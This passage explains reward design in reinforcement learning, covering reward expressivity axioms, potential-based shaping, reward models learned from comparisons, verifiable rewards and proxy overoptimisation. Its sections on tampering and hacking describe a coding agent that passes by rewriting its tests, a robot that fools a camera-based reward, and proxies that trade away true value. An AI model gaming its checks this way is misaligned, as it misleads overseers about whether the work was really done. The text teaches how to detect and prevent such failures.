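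The test used a grid with a goal square and a fire, where the robot slips sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learner quickly found one of them with the computed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

The algorithm requires Alice to know the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. A reward that passes the check in a simulator may therefore fail in the building.

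### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues begin with a designer's preferences over what happens to the agent. The designer compares runs, as well as gambles that give each run a probability, because a policy in an uncertain world can produce different runs. Bowling and colleagues ask when a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can rank all such gambles exactly as the designer does. It can do so if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

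1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the two coins are weighted, as long as the weighting is the same.
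4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and this factor depends only on the step.

The first four conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort. The designer can assign a utility to every run and set the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone, because utility then has the form

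u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

Alice's preference about polish breaks the fifth condition. After a polished kitchen she wants Bob to sweep the hall, and after a swept kitchen she wants him to polish the hall. Under the formula, the kitchen step can weaken her preference about the hall, or erase it with a factor of 0, but it can't reverse that preference or create one if she is indifferent. Whatever Alice prefers for the hall by itself, at least one of the two kitchen steps would have to do one of those two things.

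The other conditions exclude some goals too. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness excludes goals involving values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice. A designer who considers two outcomes equally good satisfies the condition, but one who cannot compare them does not. A reward function nevertheless ranks every pair of runs, including pairs about which the designer has no opinion.

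### Limits on an average

Many practical goals have the form "get as much of A as possible while keeping B above a limit". Suppose a delivery robot can spend its day in four ways. Its designer wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the expected charge left in the evening at 20% or more.

| Plan | Parcels | Charge left |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 8 | 20% |
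| Slow | 6 | 30% |
| Docked | 0 | 50% |

The designer prefers Slow to Fast because Fast breaks the limit. Suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot carries out its plan or stays docked. Slow then averages 3 parcels and 40% charge, while Fast averages 5 parcels and 30%. Both averages are within the limit, so the designer now prefers Fast. Mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

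Continuity fails as well. The designer ranks Medium above Slow and Slow above Fast, so continuity requires some mixture of Medium and Fast to be exactly as good as Slow. No such mixture exists. Any chance of Fast, however small, brings the expected charge below 20% and makes the mixture worse than Slow, and with no chance of Fast the robot is following Medium, which is better than Slow.

Combining the two quantities into one reward, parcels plus w times the percentage of charge left, cannot make the designer's best policy score higher than every alternative. Suppose that only Fast and Docked are available. The best policy is then to use Fast on three days out of four, which averages 7.5 parcels and exactly 20% charge. With w = 0.25, Fast scores 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 and Docked also scores 12.5, so the mixture ties with running Fast every day, even though running Fast every day breaks the limit.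 With any other w, using just one of the two plans every day scores highest. No other reward can make the mixture the sole best policy either, because the expected score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its parts.

Goals with limits on averages belong to a larger family, in which the objective is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a stationary reward, whose rule stays the same over time, cannot express every goal in this family.

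*Three Dogmas* responds to such results by asking only that designers know what the axioms exclude and remain open to other ways of stating goals. It lists the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions behind the field and recommends dropping the other two, which are a focus on environments at the expense of agents and a view of learning as the search for a final solution.

Hamidi and Deacon argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that the goals of living things violate the axioms in two ways. They say completeness fails at the level of evolution, because grass and grasshoppers both survive in their own niches and there is no fact about which is better. Independence fails at the level of a single animal, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget has a constrained goal like the delivery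 robot's. Its best policy may be to choose at random, with even odds, whether to forage, whereas a scalar reward always has a best policy that is deterministic.

The argument about completeness is the weaker of the two. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, but that doesn't show that either organism has an incomplete preference. And if the criterion is whether an organism survives, then in every pair, one is better or the two are equal.

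The argument about independence is sound for any animal that actually limits its average risk. Hamidi and Deacon support the premise that animals do this by noting that temperature, acidity and other bodily variables have lethal limits. But an animal that treated death as a very large loss would also avoid those limits, and its preferences could satisfy all five axioms. Hamidi and Deacon concede that having many needs does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the needs into one number and the state can record which need is urgent.

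### Ways round the limits

The simplest fix is to enlarge the state. If Bob's state in the hall also records what he did in the kitchen, Alice can give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite and 0 for doing the same. Bowling and colleagues report that later work resolved the counterexample with a construction of this kind. How much larger the state must be depends on how much of the history matters. A full record of which of twenty rooms Bob has polished has over a million possible values, but if Alice cares only how many rooms he has polished, twenty-one values are enough.

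A larger state fixes failures of the fifth condition, but it may not fix other failures. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its mean return minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward, and once the state includes that reward, a Markov reward can make the policy optimal.

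The same reward still won't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. A guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0. If each has an even chance of being replaced by a return of 0, the first becomes a gamble with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which scores −0.5, while the second still scores 0. This reversal violates independence, and remembering more would not change that.

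Another option is to keep several rewards separate. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the standard form, in which the agent maximises one reward while the others constrain its policy. Szepesvári thinks multiple objectives are usually the easiest way to specify the problems people want to solve. The delivery robot's goal fits this form directly, with parcels as the reward to maximise and a limit on the charge.

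Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) returns to Alice's counterexample and examines what a list of rewards can express. According to Bowling and colleagues, a list can express strictly more than a single reward, but only by breaking at least one axiom. In the two-room example, Alice could count polished rooms and require a total of at least one and at most one per round. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones pass. A robot that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to polish both rooms or neither would also pass, because it polishes one room on average. Anyone using separate rewards therefore needs to check whether a limit applies to every run or only to the average.

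*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total, called the stock, to the state and also changes the objective. Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus all the rewards so far. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, the designer starts the stock at −3 and gives a reward of 1 for each apple. The agent then maximizes the expected value of f(final stock), where f(x) = −|x|, which is highest when the stock ends at 0.

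They also prove that an ordinary reward can express many such objectives once the stock is part of the state. Without discounting, the reward is

reward = f(new stock) − f(old stock)

The first apple moves the stock from −3 to −2 and earns −2 − (−3) = +1. The second and third also earn +1, but the fourth moves the stock from 0 to 1 and earns −1. If the stock starts at −2, the same agent collects two apples, so the designer doesn't need a new reward function for every number of apples. With discounting, f must also keep the same ranking when future returns shrink, which −|x| does.

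In one experiment, agents moved around a grid of 16 squares where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. The researchers trained 30 agents separately and asked each for several total returns. The agents averaged 6.95 when asked for 7 and −7.87 when asked for −8. In a harder task, they had to reach a minimum return in as few steps as possible. With a minimum of 1, they took 11.6 steps on average, although the best policy needs at most 8. These were toy environments, and the harder goal was still not easy to learn, even though it could be expressed.

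When the goal includes a limit, the same approach penalises each run for its own shortfall. If the delivery robot earns one point per parcel and loses half a point for every percentage point of charge below 20%, Fast scores 10 − 5 = 5, Medium 8, Slow 6 and Docked 0. This goal satisfies independence, because a docked day can no longer make up for the shortfall on a fast one. But it differs from the original limit on the average, and the designer has to decide how bad a shortfall is.

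Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward even with the stock in the state. Suppose a policy is acceptable only if its return is certain not to be negative, and all other policies are equally bad. A safe policy is then better than an unsafe one, but the two tie if each has the same small chance of being replaced by an unsafe run, so independence fails. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that no reward expresses this goal, but their method, which tracks the whole distribution of returns, can still optimise it if the task has a fixed maximum length and no discounting.

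### A test for a goal

A designer can check most of this on paper before writing any reward.

1. Write down several pairs of complete runs, including awkward ones, and decide which run in each pair is better or whether they are equally good. If there is no answer for some pair, the reward function will supply one anyway, so it is better to choose it deliberately.
2. Take two possible endings and vary what came before them. If the better ending depends on the beginning, add the fact that makes the difference to the state.
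3. Take two policies, one better than the other, and give both the same chance of being replaced by a third. If the order changes, look for a limit on an average or a dislike of variance. Where the limit should really apply to every run, a penalty for the shortfall may do. Where it should apply to the average, use a method that handles constraints.
4. Ask whether the ideal policy has to be random. If it does, no Markov reward will make it the only best policy.
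5. If the environment is small and well understood, run the algorithm from Abel and colleagues on a list of acceptable policies.

Suppose an office manager wants a robot to clean as many different rooms as possible in a night while keeping its average noise below a limit. Step 2 shows that the state must record which rooms the robot has already cleaned, because cleaning a room again is worth nothing. Step 3 requires the manager to say whether a silent night makes up for a loud one.

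## Writing the reward signal

Even when some reward can express the goal, the designer still has to decide how to compute it. The designer can write a formula by hand, train a reward model on human judgments, or use a verifiable reward, where an automatic check such as a unit test sets the score. Engineers often combine these methods.

### Outcomes and hints

Sutton and Barto tell designers to reward what they want done, not how they think the agent should do it. In their example, a chess program should earn reward for winning and nothing for taking pieces. If a designer gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.1 for every captured piece, a program that takes twelve pieces and loses scores 1.2, more than the 1.1 for a program that wins after a single capture.

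Designers often break this rule. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers on training driving programs by reinforcement learning. They judged that in 13 of them, the reward covered hints about good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as its results. A penalty for changing lanes also falls on a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the hints from the reward that measured success.

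An outcome reward is usually sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step. Suppose the corridor robot receives no reward until it reaches the exit. If it moves left or right at random, it needs 12 steps on average to find the exit of a three-cell corridor, but about a million in a corridor of a thousand cells. Until then it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives the learner a nonzero reward on most steps, but a frequent reward can still be uninformative. For example, the −1 for each step in the corridor is the same whichever way the robot moves.

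Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, says a designed reward should leave the best policies unchanged, be interpretable to people, and be informative enough to speed up learning. Hints usually make a reward more informative but risk changing which policies are best.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Adding hints to a reward is called reward shaping. Its best-known failure occurred in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

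The corridor robot will do the same if the bonus is big enough. Suppose the designer adds +10 for every step towards the exit and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.9, walking straight out now returns 33.3, but pacing between A and B forever returns 42.6.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, which is a rough measure of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

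F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the corridor, the designer can set the potential to minus ten times the distance from the exit, which makes it −30 at A, −20 at B, −10 at C and 0 at the exit. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × (−20) + 30 = 12, the step from B to C earns 11, and the step out earns 10. The step back from B to A earns −7, which penalizes the robot for retreating.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses for three steps, starting in s₀:

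[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the run ends at the exit, the last potential is 0. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards 0. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For a robot that starts in A, this is 30, whatever the robot does afterwards.

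| Route from A | Original return | With +10 per step forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 6.2 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | −10 | 42.6 | 20 |

The potential leaves the gap between the two routes at 16.2. Loops can earn shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects people who explain the result by claiming otherwise. One round trip from A to B and back earns 12 + 0.9 × (−7) = 5.7, but a robot that loops collects no more bonus in total than a robot that leaves.

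The cancellation depends on how episodes end. If the corridor had a second door with a potential of 5, a robot that left through it would keep that 5, discounted, as extra reward. Designers normally prevent this by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Bahrpeyma points out that this leaves room for other bonuses where the designer knows more.

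Potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but not to speed up learning. If the designer gave the highest potential to the wrong end of the corridor, leaving would still be the best policy, but the robot would probably take longer to learn it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with its value estimates set to the potentials. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value estimates rather than the reward.

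Bahrpeyma limits this equivalence to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. For neural networks, Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, though in theory the constant should make no difference. The proof can fail when the potential changes during training. If a learner stores old steps and later updates only the Φ(s′) half of each bonus, the terms no longer cancel.

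Shaped returns can also mislead comparisons between runs with different starting points. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences only between sets of runs with the same distribution of starting states. In the corridor, a robot that starts in C and leaves has an original return of 10, better than the 6.2 from A. Shaping reverses this order, giving the run from C a score of 20 and the run from A a score of 36.2.

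### Scores learned from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for whether a story is cheerful or a summary is useful, so engineers use a reward model for such tasks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used one to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

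They first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's output changed. So they asked people to choose the best of four texts instead. With only two texts, A and B, their method reduces to the standard comparison formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction if A scores 102 and B scores 101, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The comparisons therefore can't show which score should count as zero, no matter how many there are. They also don't show whether a good answer to one prompt beats a good answer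 to another, since people compared only answers to the same prompt.

The formula does give the scores a unit. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring text is predicted to be preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Ziegler and colleagues then changed both the unit and the zero point by rescaling the scores so that texts from the original GPT-2 had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 0 meant that a text was about as good as the original GPT-2's average.

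That choice mattered because they also wrote part of the reward by hand. A story continuation without a full stop in the required place received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the original average. With an average of 5, the same −1 would have been a much harsher penalty, and with an average of −5, it would have rewarded the model for leaving out the full stop.

The complete reward had one more term:

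R = r(text) − β log[π(text)/ρ(text)]

Here π(text) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ(text) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the term. On average, the term penalizes the model for drifting away from the original, and it is known as a KL penalty. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty also keeps the model's texts similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy.

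A reward model also learns the labellers' shortcuts. In the summary task, the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Checking for copying is quick, so the researchers suspect that some labellers relied mostly on that check. The reward model may have predicted the labellers' choices well without measuring what the researchers meant by a good summary.

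### What an automatic check measures

A verifiable reward avoids the disagreements of human judges. When Ziegler and his co-authors labelled texts themselves, any two of them agreed on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time. A program that compares an answer with a known solution gives the same result every time, and it can check millions of answers.

When a program assigns the reward, the reward reflects only what the program tests. If it marks a maths problem by the final number, a model that makes two errors which cancel out receives full reward, and a model that writes "one half" instead of 0.5 may receive nothing. If the unit tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a function that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one passes, although it cannot sort anything else. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable, or whether it deletes a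 file while running, unless someone has written a test for that.

Engineers used automatic scores for text well before the current interest in verifiable rewards. One such score, ROUGE, measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. Ziegler and colleagues' best model trained only by reinforcement learning had lower ROUGE scores than a model trained on reference summaries, yet labellers preferred the first model's summaries in 97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles. The labellers may have overvalued copied text, so neither measure settles which summaries were better. Still, the disagreement shows that a repeatable check can be a poor measure of quality. ROUGE is a much weaker check than a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, so this result is only weak evidence about how often those are misleading.

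Verifiable rewards are often sparse as well. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and training samples sixteen attempts at a time. About 1.6% of those batches will contain a success. In the others, every reward is 0. If the baseline is the batch average, every advantage is also 0, and the model learns nothing from those batches.

The engineer could give partial credit for each test passed, but this brings back the chess problem. If eight of ten tests check only that the function accepts various kinds of input, a function that does nothing useful can earn 0.8. A safer option is to keep the total fixed and divide it among the parts of the solution. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review describes methods that take a score given at the end of a text and divide it among the tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. A correct solution still earns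 1 in total, but the division can give most of the credit to tokens that contributed nothing.

### Keeping the score out of reach

Sutton and Barto require the reward to be calculated outside the agent. This is harder to ensure when the agent is a program with access to a computer. For example, a coding agent that can edit its tests can pass by rewriting them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward tampering as corrupting the process that generates the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. To make tampering harder for the coding agent, an engineer can copy the finished code to a separate machine, run tests there that the agent has never been able to open, and send back only the result.

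Moving the scoring program doesn't protect the evidence it relies on. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera, without changing any code or touching a sensor. They also consider the line between tampering and other kinds of hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded its effects. An engineer can both deny the agent write access to the scoring system and score any attempt to interfere as a failure.

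### A sign error in 2019

A reward can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They were training a language model to write cheerful text, but after the change, training favoured the text that the reward model scored lowest.

A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. If R simply changes sign, it becomes

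−r(text) + β log[π(text)/ρ(text)]

and the model now earns reward for moving away from natural language. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The outcome makes sense if the penalty was reversed twice, once by itself and once with the rest of the reward, and so ended up with its proper sign:

−r(text) − β log[π(text)/ρ(text)]

The text therefore stayed fluent while its sentiment became as negative as possible. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished.

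The usual statistics would not have revealed the bug. Scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 keep that mean and variance when their signs change, and the reward that the training program was maximising could have risen just as it does in a correct run. Running two known texts through the complete reward calculation would have revealed the bug before training began. Suppose a cheerful text has r = 2 and an explicit one has r = −3, and the penalty is 0.1 for each. The correct code gives 1.9 and −3.1, while the faulty code gives −2.1 and 2.9, so the explicit text gets the higher reward.

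Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeller should be able to stop the training run when problems appear. The idea is modelled on the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories pull to stop the production line. It only helps if labellers regularly see fresh output, so it complements the test with two texts.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Even correct code usually computes a proxy, a stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues define exactly when a proxy could mislead. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. The definition applies to a particular environment and set of policies.

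One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward lists the value of cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Leaving out one room never reverses a ranking |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
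| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms |

The safe cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also decide at random, the safe proxy in the first row becomes hackable. Under that proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of the nights, averages 0.5, while a robot that cleans the kitchen every night scores 0. The true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, which reverses their order.

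Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. When a proxy fails this strict condition, the proof shows only that it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

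*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to the everyday meaning of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Suppose the current robot tosses a coin for each room and cleans 1.5 rooms on average. If training for the attic alone produces a robot that cleans only the attic, this is hacking, because one room is fewer than 1.5. If the current robot cleaned only 0.9 rooms on average, the new robot would be an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its method for repairing a proxy rules out hacking in this sense.

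Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training on a proxy does harm in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and built proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points, the true return rose at first and later fell. Real designers don't choose their proxies at random, so the percentage doesn't carry over to practice, but it shows that the pattern doesn't require an unusual environment.

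The explanation is geometric, and a small example illustrates it. A robot has three hours. Cleaning a room takes two hours and emptying a bin takes one. The owner cares only about clean rooms, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room or bin. Training starts from an idle robot and increases both activities equally until the robot cleans one room and empties one bin. This fills the three hours, with a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 1. The robot can then gain more proxy points only by giving up cleaning to empty bins, at two bins per room. Training ends with three bins emptied and no rooms cleaned, for a proxy score of 3 and a true score of 0.

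Early in training, the robot can improve at everything, and an imperfect proxy does no harm. Problems start when the robot reaches a limit and has to trade one thing for another. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as an angle, which is 45° in this example, and derive a rule for when to stop. Training should end when the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the sine of the angle times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here the threshold is sin 45° × √2 = 1. The gain is about 1.41 before the robot's time runs out and 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at one room and one bin.

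In experiments, the rule prevented the fall in true return every time. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as continuing could lower the return for any true reward within the assumed angle. The designer must also know how large the angle could be, because the protection can fail completely if the real angle is larger than assumed.

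### Checks before training

Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks for a reward function. They treat failure on any of the first four as a flaw and failure on any of the other four as a warning. The examples here apply the checks to an office-cleaning robot.

| Check | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The robot earns a bonus for staying near the wall, which is a hint and not an outcome |
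| Wrong preference order | A night with a flooded office scores higher than a night in the dock |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | The reward favours cleaning even when a broken vase is likely |
| Loopholes that a learner can find | In a trial run, the robot spills dust and collects it again |
| Missing attributes | Noise matters to the owner but doesn't affect the score |
| Redundant attributes | The robot pays once for breaking a vase and again for the cost of replacing it |
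| Design by trial and error | The designer adjusted the weights until one learning algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | Nobody has written down the discount factor or when an episode ends |

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary runs, one in which a car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the returns for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

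To check the tolerance for risk, the designer adds a successful drive and asks how likely success must be before driving is as good as staying parked. Suppose success earns 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The two choices are equal when

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. This reward would approve of a car that crashes on almost two drives out of three. If a trip is 10 km long and the designer will accept one crash per million kilometres, the crash has to cost about 10 million points.

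None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one came from a racing game. A huge penalty could teach an untrained agent never to leave the parking space. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

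All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used in the tuning. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when the designer is adjusting separate shaping rewards, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's idea of what the task is.

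These checks take judgment. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to search by hand for every undesired behaviour that a driving reward might encourage, and suggests starting with programs that automatically generate critical traffic situations. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of runs agrees with a person's, so a designer can compare candidate rewards before training on any of them.

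Learned and verifiable rewards need further tests. For a reward model, the engineer should score some clearly good and clearly bad texts with the complete calculation, then vary one term at a time to confirm that it moves the total in the right direction. For an automatic check, it helps to submit correct answers in unusual formats, an empty answer, and a program that only stores the expected outputs. Someone who didn't write the check should then spend an afternoon trying to get full marks without doing the task.

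## Setting the zero of the reward scale

Comparisons between texts don't determine the zero of a reward model, so the engineer has to choose one. A designer who writes a reward formula by hand has a similar choice. The formula can give a robot 1 for each clean room and 0 for each dirty one, or it can subtract 1 from both, giving 0 for a clean room and −1 for a dirty one. The two versions pose the same problem if the robot's actions can't change how many rewards it receives. If they can, a robot that cleaned well under the first version might do best under the second by driving down the stairs to end the night early.

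### Tasks that never end

Suppose a robot works in a building that never closes. Each step on the busy floor earns 1 and each step on the quiet floor earns 0.5. With γ = 0.9, staying on the busy floor is worth 10 and staying on the quiet floor is worth 5. If the owner subtracts 2 from every reward, the steps earn −1 and −1.5, and the values become −10 and −15. Every gain is now a loss, but staying on the busy floor is still better by 5.

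This holds for any offset, meaning a constant added to every reward. An offset c adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the value of every state, whatever the policy. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves it from the recursive formula for values. If every value rises by k, then each one must rise by the offset plus γk, so k = c + γk, which gives k = c/(1 − γ). The value of each action rises by the same amount as the value of the state, so the advantages don't change, and neither does any choice based on them.

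The same result can also hold without discounting. If the robot maximises its average reward per step, the offset adds c to the average of every policy. If every episode lasts 20 steps, the offset adds 20c to every undiscounted return. In all these tasks, seeking gains and avoiding losses are the same problem for an agent that has already worked out the best policy, but the offset may affect how an agent behaves while it is still learning.

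### When a cost is a reward with its sign reversed

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) states that minimising a cost is equivalent to maximising a reward when the quantity to minimise is linear in the costs of the individual steps. The total cost, the discounted total and the long-run average all satisfy this condition, and so do their expected values when the outcome is uncertain. A policy then minimises the quantity if and only if it maximises the same quantity computed with the signs of the costs reversed.

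The condition can fail when a designer cares about the worst moment. Suppose a robot can take a route with noise levels of 1 and 5 or a route with noise levels of 3 and 3, and its owner wants the loudest moment to be as quiet as possible. The second route is better because its largest cost is 3, not 5. But if the designer reverses the signs and tells the robot to maximise its largest reward, it will choose the first route, whose largest reward is −1 rather than −3. The designer would have to tell it to maximise its smallest reward instead.

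Reversing a sign, unlike adding an offset, leaves zero where it was. In the planning problems that Georgiev and colleagues study, each move has a positive cost, and a robot that stops at the goal incurs no further cost. With the signs reversed, each move earns a negative reward and stopping still earns nothing, so it is still better to have arrived than to be on the way. If a designer makes the move rewards positive by adding 2 to each, but adds nothing to the time after the stop, the robot earns more by continuing to move than by stopping at the goal.

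### An exit that ends the episode

Suppose an agent stands beside an exit. Going through it earns 1 and ends the episode, and any other step earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent should leave at once. The designer now adds an offset to every reward the agent receives.

| Offset | Leave at once | Stay forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Leave |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Leave |
| 1/9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | Either |
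| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | Stay |

An agent that leaves collects the offset c once, while an agent that stays collects it at every step, forever. Staying is better when c/(1 − γ) > 1 + c, or equivalently when c > (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 1/9 for γ = 0.9 and 1/99 for γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to the future will stay for a much smaller offset.

A negative offset creates the opposite problem. Suppose the exit is some distance away and there is a hole beside the agent. Falling in earns −1 and ends the episode. Without an offset, the agent never chooses the hole, because even standing still is worth 0. The designer then adds −0.2 to every reward, perhaps to make the agent hurry. The hole now costs 1.2 and standing still forever costs 2. Walking to an exit n steps away returns

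0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9)

which is −1.12 for n = 12 and −1.21 for n = 13. The agent therefore walks to an exit up to 12 steps away, but jumps into the hole if the exit is 13 or more steps away.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, make the argument with two slot machines. A player who can quit should keep playing a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that pays between −1 and 0. If the player can't quit, the best way to play is the same on both machines.

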